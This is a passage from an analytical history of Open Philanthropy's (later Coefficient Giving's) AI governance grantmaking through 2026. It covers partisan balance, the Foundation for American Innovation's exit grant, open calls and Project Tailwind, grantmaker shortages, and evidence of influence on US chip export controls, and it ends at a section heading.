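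A president can make some rules without Congress, but the next president can undo them. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office. In a July 2026 hiring notice, *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, Coefficient Giving therefore sought people who could build support for AI governance "that survives changes in power".

This reasoning is specific to Washington. Democrats have such large majorities in California's legislature that SB 53 needed no Republican votes. Bipartisanship also has a drawback, because a funder that wants both parties' approval will tend to favor mild proposals.

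In November 2024, nine days after Trump's election, Muehlhauser wrote under the username lukeprog that almost all the US work Open Philanthropy funded was nonpartisan or bipartisan, and that it engaged policymakers from both parties. But he said most people in AI governance, whether or not Open Philanthropy funded them, were personally left of center and had more contacts on that side. He considered work with conservative audiences "especially urgent and neglected".

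### The Foundation for American Innovation

Open Philanthropy had just stopped funding the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank with conservative contacts. FAI started in Silicon Valley in 2014 and relaunched under its present name in 2023, according to its *About us* page. Its offices are near the US Capitol.

FAI openly aims its AI work at the right. FAI and Samuel Hammond, one of its policy experts, launched a six-week "conservative AI policy fellowship" for people who work on policy in Washington, according to blog extracts collected in Scene Wiki's *Foundation for American Innovation*. The Bradley Impact Fund, which serves conservative donors, gave FAI $170,180 between 2022 and 2024, according to Grantable's *Foundation for American Innovation*.

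In June 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended $552,500 for FAI's policy research and advocacy on AI safety. Republicans had taken control of the House that January, and Congress was just starting to look for advice on AI.

Open Philanthropy recommended another $423,500 for the same work in July 2024, the date given in Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation* (2024). Open Philanthropy called this an "exit grant", a last payment that gives a grantee time to find other money. The grant was about three-quarters the size of the first, so FAI had some time to adjust. Open Philanthropy gave no reason for the exit in its description of the grant.

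FAI found other money for general support. Jaan Tallinn, who also funds GovAI, was already a donor before the exit. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), which organizes the evaluation of many of Tallinn's grants, listed $189,000 for FAI in the second half of 2023. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) then recommended $777,000. That is more than either of Open Philanthropy's grants, though FAI could spend it on any of its work.

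The Packard Foundation's *The Foundation for American Innovation* (2025) lists a still larger grant, $1.7 million over two years, for a project on reforming the federal government. That grant did not replace the lost AI funding.

Tallinn has similar concerns to Open Philanthropy, but the evaluators in his 2025 round recommended more for FAI than for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which got $572,000. Open Philanthropy's published grants to IAPS total $15.4 million, almost 16 times what it gave FAI. This difference between the donors makes it harder to argue that FAI's work was simply too weak to fund. It doesn't prove political bias, since Tallinn's evaluators could take into account what each group already had.

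### What Good Ventures said in 2024

The exit grant came a month after *An update from Good Ventures* announced that the foundation was leaving a handful of "sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its annual giving. Good Ventures wrote that it had made the decision itself, not Open Philanthropy's staff, that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work, and that it hoped other donors would step in. It did not name the sub-causes.

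Moskovitz discussed the decision at length in the comments on Berger's *Linkpost: An update from Good Ventures* (2024). He said he felt responsible for whatever his money supported and had too little time and energy to judge and defend so many kinds of work. He objected when readers reduced this to a fear of bad publicity. One of the burdens he mentioned was anxiety about "potential retribution" for the couple's national political work that year. Moskovitz is a large donor to Democratic campaigns, but he wasn't talking about conservative AI groups, so his comments don't explain the decision on FAI.

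Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, made the much stronger claim that Open Philanthropy would fund no policy work even slightly right of center. Habryka had reason to be unhappy, because Lightcone had lost Good Ventures' support. He labeled his comment as speculation, as a repost in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift* shows.

Muehlhauser rejected that version but confirmed part of it. On November 19, posting as lukeprog, he wrote that Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy "some time ago" that it didn't consider itself the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy". He called the boundaries somewhat fuzzy and thought they might shift. A reader asked which kinds he meant, but he did not reply.

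The best evidence about why FAI lost its funding is circumstantial. FAI was a right-of-center group doing AI policy advocacy, and it received its exit grant a month after Good Ventures announced its exits. Neither organization has publicly said that the limit was the reason.

### Whether other donors filled the gap

Muehlhauser thought the limit should make little difference to anyone's plans. His team had searched for right-of-center projects for years and found only a few that looked good enough. He estimated that other donors had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, available for such projects, and said his team had consistently been able to help them find funding. He also pointed out that Good Ventures still paid for a lot of work that reached Republicans, such as the Horizon fellowships.

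He acknowledged that the other donors turned down most of Open Philanthropy's recommendations. That can be true even if most of the recommended projects get money from someone. Suppose five donors each accept 20% of what they see and decide independently. The chance that at least one of them accepts a project is:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

So two-thirds of the projects would find a donor. The real figure would probably be lower, because donors with similar concerns tend to like the same projects, and a small donor may not be able to fund a whole think tank.

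Habryka's best argument was that the limit discourages people from starting conservative AI policy groups. They know that the field's largest donor may not fund them and that the donors who might replace it refuse most requests. Some will decide not to try, and Open Philanthropy will then see few good proposals. The shortage of projects that Muehlhauser cited could therefore be partly a result of the limit he was defending. He had been searching for years, which suggests that the limit wasn't the only cause, but he couldn't have found groups that people had been discouraged from starting.

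Another reader, Jason, objected to the secrecy but didn't blame Good Ventures for refusing grants that conflicted with its values. He argued that if people know the main donor won't fund something, some of them can choose to earn money and fund it themselves.

Open Philanthropy didn't publish a list of the right-of-center AI groups it had referred to other donors. FAI survived the change, but Tallinn had already been supporting it, so his later grant may have been unrelated to any recommendation from Open Philanthropy.

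On October 1, 2025, in an update to the discussion of his 2024 post, Berger announced that Good Ventures would consider "a wider range of recommendations in right-of-center AI policy". It would decide case by case for now, and he hoped to share clearer criteria later. He didn't think this was a big change, since Open Philanthropy was working with more donors by then. The July 2026 hiring notice includes a commitment to support "cross-partisan coalitions" but doesn't specify which conservative groups Good Ventures would fund.

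The limit was badly timed. Republicans won the presidency and both chambers of Congress in November 2024, and for most of the following year, Open Philanthropy's main donor was still unwilling to fund some of the advocates Republicans were most likely to trust.

### Sorting ten grantees

One way to test the bipartisan aim is to sort the grantees by political leaning. The sample here is ten US think tanks, training institutes and advocacy groups that received published awards for AI governance between 2017 and 2025. An organization counts as left or right only if it openly presents itself, or its AI work, as progressive or conservative. Otherwise, it counts as having no declared side. Longterm Wiki's *Wilson Center*, for example, preserves a grant description of the center as a "non-partisan policy forum".

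| Declared leaning | Organizations | Published awards | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | None | $0 | 0% |
| No declared side | CSET, RAND, IAPS, Horizon, Wilson Center, Americans for Responsible Innovation, CNAS, Vista Institute, LawAI | At least $161.3 million | 99.4% |
| Right | FAI | $976,000 | 0.6% |

CSET accounts for more than half of the money. Without it, FAI's share rises to 1.4%. The sample leaves out the Institute for Progress because Open Philanthropy filed its grants to the institute under innovation policy. Coefficient Giving calls the institute nonpartisan, so including it would lower FAI's share.

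The sample consists of well-documented grantees and is neither random nor complete. The amounts for several of them are minimums. The sample also excludes any grants that Open Philanthropy kept out of its database, and a conservative group might well prefer not to be listed there.

A more serious weakness is that the word "nonpartisan" is a poor guide to the politics of an organization's staff. US law forbids charities from supporting candidates, so nearly all charities use the word or something like it. Muehlhauser's description of the field suggests that many of the nine groups with no declared side have mostly left-of-center staff. The result is therefore better evidence that few grantees spoke to conservatives as fellow conservatives than that the center was balanced.

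Sorting the grantees by their leaders' careers would give a less tidy result, and a leader's old job is a poor guide to an organization's advice. Jason Matheny of RAND ran the intelligence community's research agency under both Barack Obama and Trump, then worked in Biden's White House. Brad Carson, who has led Americans for Responsible Innovation, is a former Democratic congressman, while CNAS's chief executive, Richard Fontaine, advised the Republican senator John McCain.

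In November 2024, a commenter on *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* gave a language model a spreadsheet of all the year's Open Philanthropy grants and asked it to sort them by politics. The commenter concluded that there were no public examples of right-of-center grants. FAI's exit grant dated from that July, but Open Philanthropy may not have published it yet. Another reader objected that the model seemed to treat global health and animal advocacy as left-wing causes. Counting those grants, which have nothing to do with AI policy, would make the AI grants look more partisan than they are.

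### An invitation to the whole spectrum

Conservatives could also apply for funding through the call for AI governance proposals. In it, Coefficient Giving described itself as nonpartisan, called AI governance "a bipartisan issue" and welcomed proposals "from across the political spectrum". Applicants could let it share their materials with other donors, so a project that Good Ventures didn't want to fund might still get funding from another donor. Muehlhauser had specifically told people who wanted to start or expand a right-of-center group to apply.

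The call's other terms made it less useful for this purpose. Coefficient Giving preferred applicants with a record of relevant work and generally discouraged proposals for new organizations with broad aims. If the field had too few conservative groups, someone would have to start more, but a new think tank usually has a broad aim and no record. The call was much better suited to an established conservative institution that wanted to add an AI project.

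Coefficient Giving also told applicants that being familiar with its perspective on AI would probably improve their chances, though it expected many successful applicants to disagree with its staff. It hasn't published a breakdown of the winners by politics, which would be hard to record fairly anyway, so the invitation is good evidence of what the funder wanted but not of whom it funded.

### The attacks of September 2026

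The value of conservative allies became obvious in September 2026, when Trump officials began attacking effective altruism, a movement whose ideas and members have played a large part in AI safety. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, called its ideology "dangerous". In *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) reported fears that the attacks would undo the emerging agreement on AI rules.

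The movement is an easy target for Republicans. In a 2024 survey cited by Forlini, 70% of its members were left-leaning. That figure doesn't describe Coefficient Giving's grantees, many of whom have never belonged to the movement. But a politician who wants to discredit a grantee can ignore that distinction, especially if the grantee's main donor also gives to Democrats.

The attacks don't seem to have turned the public or the government against AI safety. A Politico poll found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that within weeks, Trump signed the voluntary accord with AI companies, and the administration's Super Intelligence Force gave Michael the job of setting up AI incident reporting, which was one of Muehlhauser's twelve ideas. Officials who dislike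 a movement can evidently still adopt a policy its members favor, perhaps more easily if the proposal doesn't carry the movement's name.

### Election money that a foundation can't give

AI companies' investors and safety supporters also fought over the midterm elections that November. Both sides used super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited amounts on campaigns if they don't coordinate with the candidates. Leading the Future, the main super PAC opposed to strict AI rules, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By mid-October 2026, it had spent $28.4 million, including $8.2 million to defeat Alex Bores, a New York Democrat. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who has since called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

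AI safety supporters built a network with a branch for each party. A 501(c)(4) called Public First Action funds a nonpartisan committee, one for Democrats called Jobs and Democracy, and one for Republicans called Defending Our Values, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Carson started the network with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman. The Open Philanthropy Action Fund gave a grant to Carson's other organization, Americans for Responsible Innovation, in 2024, before the network existed. That grant doesn't show that the fund paid for the network.

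Good Ventures could not have paid for any of these campaigns, because US tax law forbids private foundations and public charities to support or oppose candidates. The ban also covers FAI, CSET and the other charities Good Ventures funds. A 501(c)(4) may campaign as long as that isn't its main activity, and Moskovitz and Tuna may give their own money to any committee.

Outsiders can't tell who paid for much of the safety side's campaigning. By the time of Transformer's article, Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to its committees. Its only publicly known donor was Anthropic, which had barred the use of its $20 million for influencing federal elections, so the $5.5 million came from undisclosed donors. The article doesn't link Coefficient Giving or its main donors to the money, but the secrecy makes it hard for anyone in the field to prove they weren't involved.

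The network has a Republican branch, but its choice of allies was still disputed. A reader of the Transformer article complained that it backed Trump-aligned conservatives with no real commitment to AI safety against more moderate Republicans, and that its spending in contested primaries was alienating possible allies on the left. Other safety committees took sides more openly. Tomorrow Together, a new Democratic committee, announced $4 million in spending and attacked Republicans over AI in close races.

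Leading the Future also struggled to stay bipartisan. Hashim and Irwin wrote that it had courted donors from both parties and then alienated some of them with partisan moves. Conway, a Democrat, reportedly regretted giving to it. A think tank can work with both parties on a bill for years, but a committee that spends money on a close general election usually has to antagonize one of them.

### Different parties, similar concerns

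The record suggests that the funder sincerely wanted support from both parties but could not always act on it. Staff looked for conservative projects, funded FAI when Congress began to take an interest, and sent similar proposals to other donors when Good Ventures held back. Coefficient Giving later put Watney, who has worked at think tanks both left and right of center, in charge of US policy. Muehlhauser was open about the limit once readers pressed him, but he should probably have mentioned it in his original post, which was meant to correct misconceptions about what his organization would fund.

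A more skeptical view is that party labels hardly matter because Open Philanthropy chooses people who share its outlook. Its call for proposals excluded work that wasn't likely to be relevant to catastrophic risks, and it paid FAI specifically for work meant to improve AI safety. A Republican and a Democrat who both think AI could kill millions of people may agree with each other about AI more than with party colleagues who think the danger is exaggerated.

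Muehlhauser answered that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it on fundamental premises, including whether AI poses catastrophic risks at all. He said grantees sometimes advocated nearly opposite policies. Berger and Oehlsen cited an essay contest whose top prize went to the Forecasting Research Institute for a paper that strongly challenged Open Philanthropy's thinking on AI risk. These are examples of openness, but they come mostly from research, where a funder can learn from being wrong. A grant to an advocacy group that opposed the funder's aims would be much harder to justify.

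Some selection is reasonable, since a charity that wants to prevent catastrophes has no duty to fund people who think such catastrophes won't happen. This selection also leaves room for arguments that conservatives tend to like. For example, Berger and Oehlsen want democracies to keep their lead in AI over authoritarian countries, and one of FAI's fellows has publicly attacked Nvidia, which lobbies to sell advanced chips to China.

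The skeptics are right that the funder's agenda is narrower than its language about the whole political spectrum suggests. But that doesn't explain why FAI lost its grant, because FAI was working on that agenda. Good Ventures' limit on right-of-center advocacy is a better explanation, and Good Ventures could lift that limit without changing its views on AI.

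## An open call, a search for founders and a new US policy team, 2025 to 2026

Open Philanthropy opened a request for proposals on AI governance on July 17, 2024, in a forum post by Julian Hazell, a member of Muehlhauser's team. Anyone could apply, and the call stayed open for just over 18 months, including all of 2025. Coefficient Giving says it runs open calls only occasionally and that its staff typically find most grantees themselves.

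### What the call offered

The call covered six subjects:

- technical AI governance, such as ways to test models or protect them from theft;
- government policy, in enough detail for officials to debate it and carry it out;
- policies for frontier AI companies, such as promises to add particular safeguards if a model gains a particular ability;
- international governance, including cooperation between the most important states;
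- law;
- strategic analysis, such as how AI might cause a catastrophe and how soon.

Applicants could propose a research project, a training or mentorship program, general support for an existing organization, or some other project. Coefficient Giving's examples of other projects included a database of AI incidents and a website that tracks AI companies' safety promises.

The call also gave eight examples of training programs. Five were at organizations that Open Philanthropy funded: the Wilson Center, GovAI, Horizon, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and Talos. The examples gave newcomers a good idea of what Open Philanthropy liked, but they also show how much its existing grantees had shaped its preferences.

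Grantmakers judged proposals on six criteria: a plausible account of how the work would make a catastrophe less likely or less severe, a good record, sound judgment under uncertainty, the project's risks, a reasonable budget, and the size of the request. Along with the budget, they weighed the time a project would take from other people, such as the evaluators. A new grantee would usually get $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and perhaps more after it showed results.

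### One applicant's path

Dana Reyes, an invented applicant, is an engineer at a public university in Ohio. She wants to work out how inspectors could check what a data center is doing without learning a company's secrets, and needs $300,000 a year for two years.

She starts with a short form called an expression of interest, which should take no more than an hour if she already has a plan. She chooses technical AI governance as the subject and a research project as the type. At this stage, grantmakers look mainly at how she says the work would help, her record and her judgment. She should explain who would use her method, perhaps a regulator enforcing a limit on training runs, and why that would reduce the risk of a catastrophe, because a general claim that inspections would make AI safer isn't enough.

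Reyes can also let other donors see her application. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, estimated that these donors would probably give more than $50 million to the field in 2024. It told applicants that sharing would make funding substantially more likely, but warned that money was very tight and that some proposals it liked would get no funding. By its estimate, philanthropy aimed at catastrophic AI risks came to less than $200 million a year, compared with about $10 billion for climate change in 2022.

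The funder aims to respond to an applicant's idea within three weeks. If it likes the idea, the applicant spends another two to six hours on a full proposal and waits up to three more weeks. The applicant then meets an investigator, who may ask for changes to the plan or budget. The investigation that follows usually takes one to three months, and approval takes another week or two. In 2024, the median time from approval to payment was 50 days for US universities and 22 days for other US nonprofits.

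If both replies take the full three weeks, Reyes gets the money about four to six and a half months after sending the form, not counting her writing time. The money could come sooner, because Coefficient Giving sometimes skips the early steps for people who have already sent a proposal through an open call.

The short form mainly helps the people who don't get funded. If 100 people each spend an hour on it and ten of them go on to spend four hours on a full proposal, applicants spend 140 hours in total. If everyone had to complete both, they would spend 500 hours, and the extra 360 would all come from people the funder would have turned down anyway.

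The call discouraged new organizations with several broad aims, so Reyes would have had a harder time proposing a new institute that did research, trained officials and advised Congress. It did allow a new organization to house one well-defined project. If she had needed only $50,000, the funder would have preferred that she try smaller funders first, such as the Long-Term Future Fund.

### Why the call closed

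By October 16, 2024, three months after the call opened, applications had overwhelmed the staff. Open Philanthropy still read every submission but began to reject some ideas it would previously have investigated. Most rejected applicants got no feedback, so someone like Reyes couldn't tell whether the staff had found her idea weak or had run out of time.

The call closed on January 25, 2026. Coefficient Giving said it wanted to spend more staff time on "proactively identifying and addressing gaps" that might be critical. It expected its governance funding to keep growing that year and thought it would probably hold more open calls, but had not decided when. Muehlhauser later said his team had received no good applications for many of the gaps it saw, and that he would rather have had enough staff to do both.

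Coefficient Giving has not published how many people applied, how many received money or how much the call awarded in total. Outsiders therefore can't calculate a success rate. They also can't find out how many recipients were new to the funder, which would be the best test of whether the call was worth running.

### Open calls and direct search

A commenter on the forum post *What's wrong with grantmaking* calls evaluating proposals "passive grantmaking". This passivity is the main weakness of open calls. If nobody wants to run an incident database, nobody will apply to run one, however badly the field needs it. A grantmaker who searches directly can decide that the database should exist, find a suitable person and offer them the money.

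Direct search has worked well for Open Philanthropy before. It built its largest governance grant around Jason Matheny, whom it already admired, and the people who later founded Horizon ran their fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy. It could plan both projects with people it knew, without reading hundreds of weaker proposals.

But a search depends on whom the grantmakers know and on whether they have identified the right gaps. Muehlhauser had spent years unsure which policies would help, so he had particular reason to want proposals from people who saw the problem differently, and an open call is one of the easiest ways to get them.

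Open calls are also fairer, because everyone can read the criteria and fill out the same form, but well-connected applicants still have an advantage. One test quoted in the same discussion is how strongly former colleagues endorse the applicant, and a grantmaker will find an endorsement more useful if it comes from someone whose judgment she knows.

Direct search also makes it harder to judge the results. A grantmaker who spots a gap, designs an organization to fill it and recruits the founder has a personal stake in its success. If the same person later investigates the renewal, they may find it hard to admit that the idea was wrong. Assigning renewals to a different investigator would help but take more staff time.

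One compromise would have been an annual AI governance call on two or three subjects, open for a month. It would have taken much less staff time than the old call and still given strangers a way to apply. Astralis Foundation limited its call on middle powers to one subject, with a fixed budget and a closing date, and aimed to give applicants an initial answer within four weeks and a final decision within eight. Coefficient Giving also used an open call in 2026 to find people who wanted to run philanthropic funds.

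### Watney and the division of policy work

On July 9, 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress, had become its first managing director of public policy. He oversees US AI policy, government relations and the Abundance and Growth Fund, which supports work in areas such as housing and scientific progress. Muehlhauser's team now focuses on international policy.

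Watney said handling AI well would take "wise, capable institutions", many of which don't exist yet. He wanted philanthropy to make sure carefully examined ideas were ready and thoughtful people could debate them. This is close to the argument for founding CSET in 2019, except that Watney expects to build many institutions.

His team started hiring that summer, with applications due on August 2. Coefficient Giving wanted people who understood the technology, could find founders or could build political coalitions. Total pay for the grantmaking jobs ranged from $189,000 to $280,000. New grantmakers would direct tens of millions of dollars a year, and sometimes much more, and had to work in person at an office in Washington. They will probably get to know congressional staff and think tanks much better there than they could from San Francisco, but they may also find it easier to fund people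 they meet at Washington events than people who live elsewhere.

Watney's wide responsibilities should help people share what they learn, but a think tank might hesitate to contradict Coefficient Giving's government relations staff when their boss also oversees its next grant. Watney's old institute is a more specific problem, because its past grants came from the innovation program, now part of the fund he supervises. The announcement didn't explain who would decide on the institute's next grant.

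### Project Tailwind

In September 2026, Coefficient Giving opened a public call with almost the opposite attitude to new organizations. *Project Tailwind* invites founders to take on critical problems that "no one owns". According to *About Project Tailwind*, founders should care more about solving big problems than about making big profits.

| | AI governance call | Project Tailwind |
|---|---|---|
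| Subject | AI governance | Any direct work on catastrophic AI risks |
| New organizations | Discouraged if their aims were broad | The main purpose |
| Usual starting amount | $200,000 to $2 million a year | $200,000 to $2 million over 9 to 18 months |
| Replies | Planned for every applicant | Not promised to every applicant |

Teams that are ready to launch can ask for $2 million to $20 million over 18 to 36 months. The largest awards start at $20 million and can exceed $200 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*. CSET's founding grant of $55 million would have been in this range. A founder who makes good progress can ask for more after three months without waiting for the first grant to end.

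Tailwind covers both technical work and policy, but many of the institutions it takes as models do governance work. Aviation has certification authorities and accident investigators, medicine has regulators for clinical trials, and finance has independent auditors. Coefficient Giving thinks AI needs a similar set of safety institutions.

A private founder can copy only part of these models. Aviation authorities can ground an airplane, and accident investigators can demand evidence. A nonprofit that investigates AI accidents would depend on companies to cooperate unless a government gave it legal powers. It could still develop methods for officials to adopt later. An independent auditor could find clients immediately, since six large companies have promised the White House that they would hire one.

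In May 2026, before Tailwind began, Muehlhauser wanted to see similar policy projects, including a credible scorecard of AI companies, technology to verify that parties are keeping an agreement, and more specialized auditors. The Tailwind team has its own list of initiatives but also welcomes other ideas.

The selection process is fast. Promising candidates send a proposal and then pitch their plans in a short meeting, though very strong ones can skip the proposal. Coefficient Giving automatically filters out proposals that have no direct connection to catastrophic AI risks or that its software identifies as AI-written. Such software can wrongly flag a proposal, and an applicant who gets no reply may never learn that this happened.

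To reach people outside its circle, Coefficient Giving is also using talent scouts, a bounty for successful referrals, and pitch days with other organizations. This combines an open call with direct search, though the scouts will probably start with people they know. Coefficient Giving is especially interested in staff at frontier AI companies, who often know more about their companies' systems than anyone outside. They may also own shares in the company they leave, which would be a serious conflict of interest for someone founding an auditing firm.

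Tailwind also advises against starting a new organization in some cases. It recommends that founders talk to groups already working on a problem, because a new team at an existing organization can use its expertise and contacts. Coefficient Giving will consider such teams, so a university or an established think tank can apply. It will also consider for-profit companies with a charitable purpose if they are public-benefit corporations.

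### Faster approvals and larger commitments

Under the older procedure, an investigator needed approval from a manager and from senior leadership. By September 2026, a typical grant needed active approval from only one person besides the main investigator, according to Coefficient Giving. The organization had also shortened investigations and removed steps that caused delay, especially for grants that were clearly good enough.

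Its example was an initial $10 million for the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation.

Quick approval is riskier for policy grants than for technical research, given Open Philanthropy's old worry about supporting harmful policies. It makes sense when renewing a grant to a think tank with a good record, but another skeptical person should probably review a grant for a new advocacy campaign.

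Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building also grew, from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025, and in September it expected to commit more than $1 billion for the year.

The description of these totals doesn't mention AI governance, so they can't be read as spending on it. They aren't strictly separate from governance grants, though, because the same statement gives Epoch AI's renewal, which Muehlhauser helped recommend, as an example of growth. Adding the governance team's $140 million for 2025 to the $351 million could therefore count some grants twice. The statement gives no separate figure for governance in 2026.

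Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving, for technical research on making AI systems do what people intend. That was more than Muehlhauser's whole team had directed in 2025. Redwood Research, another technical group, is getting more than $70 million over two years.

Coefficient Giving gave two main reasons for moving so quickly. First, many experts now think transformative AI might arrive within a few years. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking agrees, but acknowledged being uncertain. Second, it expects other donors to bring much more money to the field, and it wants organizations to grow early enough to use that money well, because hiring and planning take time even for well-funded groups.

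The new money may not arrive. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, describes asking others in the field how likely AI companies were to lose something like 80% of their value within two years. One had a 10% estimate from Anthropic's Claude and would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn have a lot of their wealth invested in AI. If half of a donor's wealth were in these companies, an 80% fall would reduce the total by 40%. Organizations that had just tripled their staff would then have to make painful cuts, although AI progress might also have slowed enough to make their work less urgent.

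### Too few grantmakers

Staff time is still Coefficient Giving's main constraint. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* likewise warns that much of the new money could take years to spend because the field has so few people to direct it. The article isn't fully independent evidence, since Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' main funder and used to employ the article's author.

Small grants are harder to justify because of the time they take to investigate. Muehlhauser estimated in May that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Over 1,800 working hours, $30 million comes to about $17,000 an hour. At that rate, a grantmaker who spends 30 hours investigating a $200,000 grant could have directed about $500,000 in the same time. A small grant can still be worth the hours, but only if it does much more good per dollar.

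A critic who has sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund doubted the shortage was unavoidable. The critic named five AI safety organizations that could use an extra $10 million. The fund's temporary evaluators move millions of dollars after a month or two of work, so the critic thought Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same.

Muehlhauser replied that some organizations wanted to depend less on Coefficient Giving, some could spend more money but not effectively enough to meet its standard, and others were waiting for a grantmaker to have time for them. He also expected most of the new staff time to go into strategy and the search for founders, which take far more work per dollar granted than responding to applications.

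The shortage is partly a result of the new strategy, because designing organizations and recruiting their leaders takes more staff time than reading proposals. The extra work is worthwhile if the new organizations turn out much better than the ones that would have applied, but most are too new for anyone to know.

Hiring more people, the obvious answer, has been slow. Muehlhauser said the AI teams often hired fewer people than they had planned, and in May they extended a deadline because too few had applied. Several members of his team had joined soon after university and directed a great deal of money within 18 months. But junior grantmakers need experienced managers, and Coefficient Giving has too few of those as well.

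## What can be shown about effects on policy

Open Philanthropy made these grants hoping to change what governments and companies do about AI. Its grantees can easily show what they published and whom they met, but it is much harder to show that a law or rule would have been different without them.

It is hard to show that a grant changed policy, partly because many groups usually push for the same measure. Suppose five groups campaign for a bill and any three of them would have been enough to pass it. The bill would still have passed if one group had been missing, but it would have failed if none of them had existed. A donor who funded one of the five could honestly claim to have helped, and a critic could honestly reply that the bill would have passed without the donor's money.

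Officials could settle some of these questions, but they rarely say what influenced their decisions. Senator Nunn's praise for Ash Carter's report on Soviet nuclear weapons was an exception. An official who admits that a think tank wrote part of a rule also invites the kind of criticism that Horizon's fellows received.

Grantees have an incentive to emphasize their influence on policy, because a reputation for influence helps them raise money. In its 2021 announcement of new funding, CSET called the money a vote of confidence in its "policy outcomes", and its director said policymakers in both parties had relied on its research to make decisions. CSET didn't identify any of those decisions in the announcement.

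### A ladder of evidence

Claims of influence differ in how much they prove. This table puts the weakest kind of evidence first.

| Rung | What counts as evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Published | A dated report or proposal | Whether any official read it |
| 2. Cited | A reference in a government document | Whether it changed a decision or supported one already made |
| 3. Consulted | Testimony, a briefing, a comment to an agency or a job in government | Whether officials took the advice |
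| 4. Text adopted | The group's wording, number or mechanism in the final rule | Whether officials would have chosen it anyway |
| 5. Adopted because of the group | Drafts or officials' accounts showing that the measure would otherwise have been absent, weaker or later | Whether the measure did any good |

Groups can skip rungs. For example, an adviser can get a sentence into a rule without publishing it first. Only the fifth rung shows an effect, and that effect may be small if the group only sped up a rule that was coming anyway.

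### The 2022 controls on chips for China

On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department announced export controls that CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* describes as the most expansive in decades. They restricted China's ability to buy certain high-end chips, build and maintain supercomputers, and make advanced chips.

CSET's research came well before the controls. Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn published *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* in April 2020, and Khan and two colleagues published a study of China's chipmaking equipment in March 2021. CSET's *Preserving the Chokepoints* cites both. According to CSET, reports by the White House, the National Security Commission on AI and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had all cited its work by August 2021, but CSET didn't say whether they had cited the chip studies.

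CSET also advised government bodies directly. According to CSET, its fellow Emily Weinstein proposed a new export control regime to a congressional advisory commission. The center also submitted a comment to the Commerce Department bureau that writes export controls.

The strongest link to policy is through staff. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and hired Ben Buchanan, who had led CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity. The news site Semafor later called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of the Biden administration's chip restrictions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed it every month, so CSET's donors did not pay for his White House work. Buchanan told the Examiner that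 he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

This evidence clearly reaches the third rung. It reaches the fourth only loosely, because a former CSET researcher helped design the policy but nobody has traced its text to CSET's studies. The policy also matches the research only in part. China can depend on foreign chips only if it can buy them, so a policy of keeping it dependent would block chipmaking machines but allow many chip sales. The October controls restricted both the machines and the chips.

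The government would probably have tightened controls without CSET. National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan said the old "sliding scale" strategy of staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough. The first Trump administration had already restricted sales to Huawei and to China's largest chipmaker, SMIC. Atlantic Council's *United States–China semiconductor standoff* treats the chip rules as part of a much wider turn toward competition with China. CNAS also recommended deeper controls on chipmaking equipment, though it also received money from Open Philanthropy. If CNAS's advice mattered, CSET deserves less credit for the controls, but Open Philanthropy may deserve just as much.

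CSET probably had more influence on the details than on the decision to act. Officials who wanted to slow Chinese chipmaking had to know which machines China couldn't replace, and CSET had spent two years working that out. It is harder to say whether other analysts would have given them the same answer.

The Examiner reported that the Trump administration "ultimately rescinded the rule restricting chip exports". This describes the January 2025 rule on exports to most of the world, not the 2022 controls, which still shape American policy. In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close a loophole in the controls, and CSET has described press coverage of a bipartisan bill that would reinforce them. Trump has also loosened the controls, announcing in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.

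It is still unclear whether the controls made AI safer. They may have kept some dangerous capabilities out of China for a time, but they also gave the Chinese government another reason to build its own chip industry and distrust American proposals on AI safety. Open Philanthropy paid for CSET's launch partly because it thought officials cared too much about technological superiority, yet Sullivan's new goal was as large a lead as possible. If CSET did influence the controls, its biggest effect may have been to help officials pursue superiority more effectively.

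### The 2023 executive order

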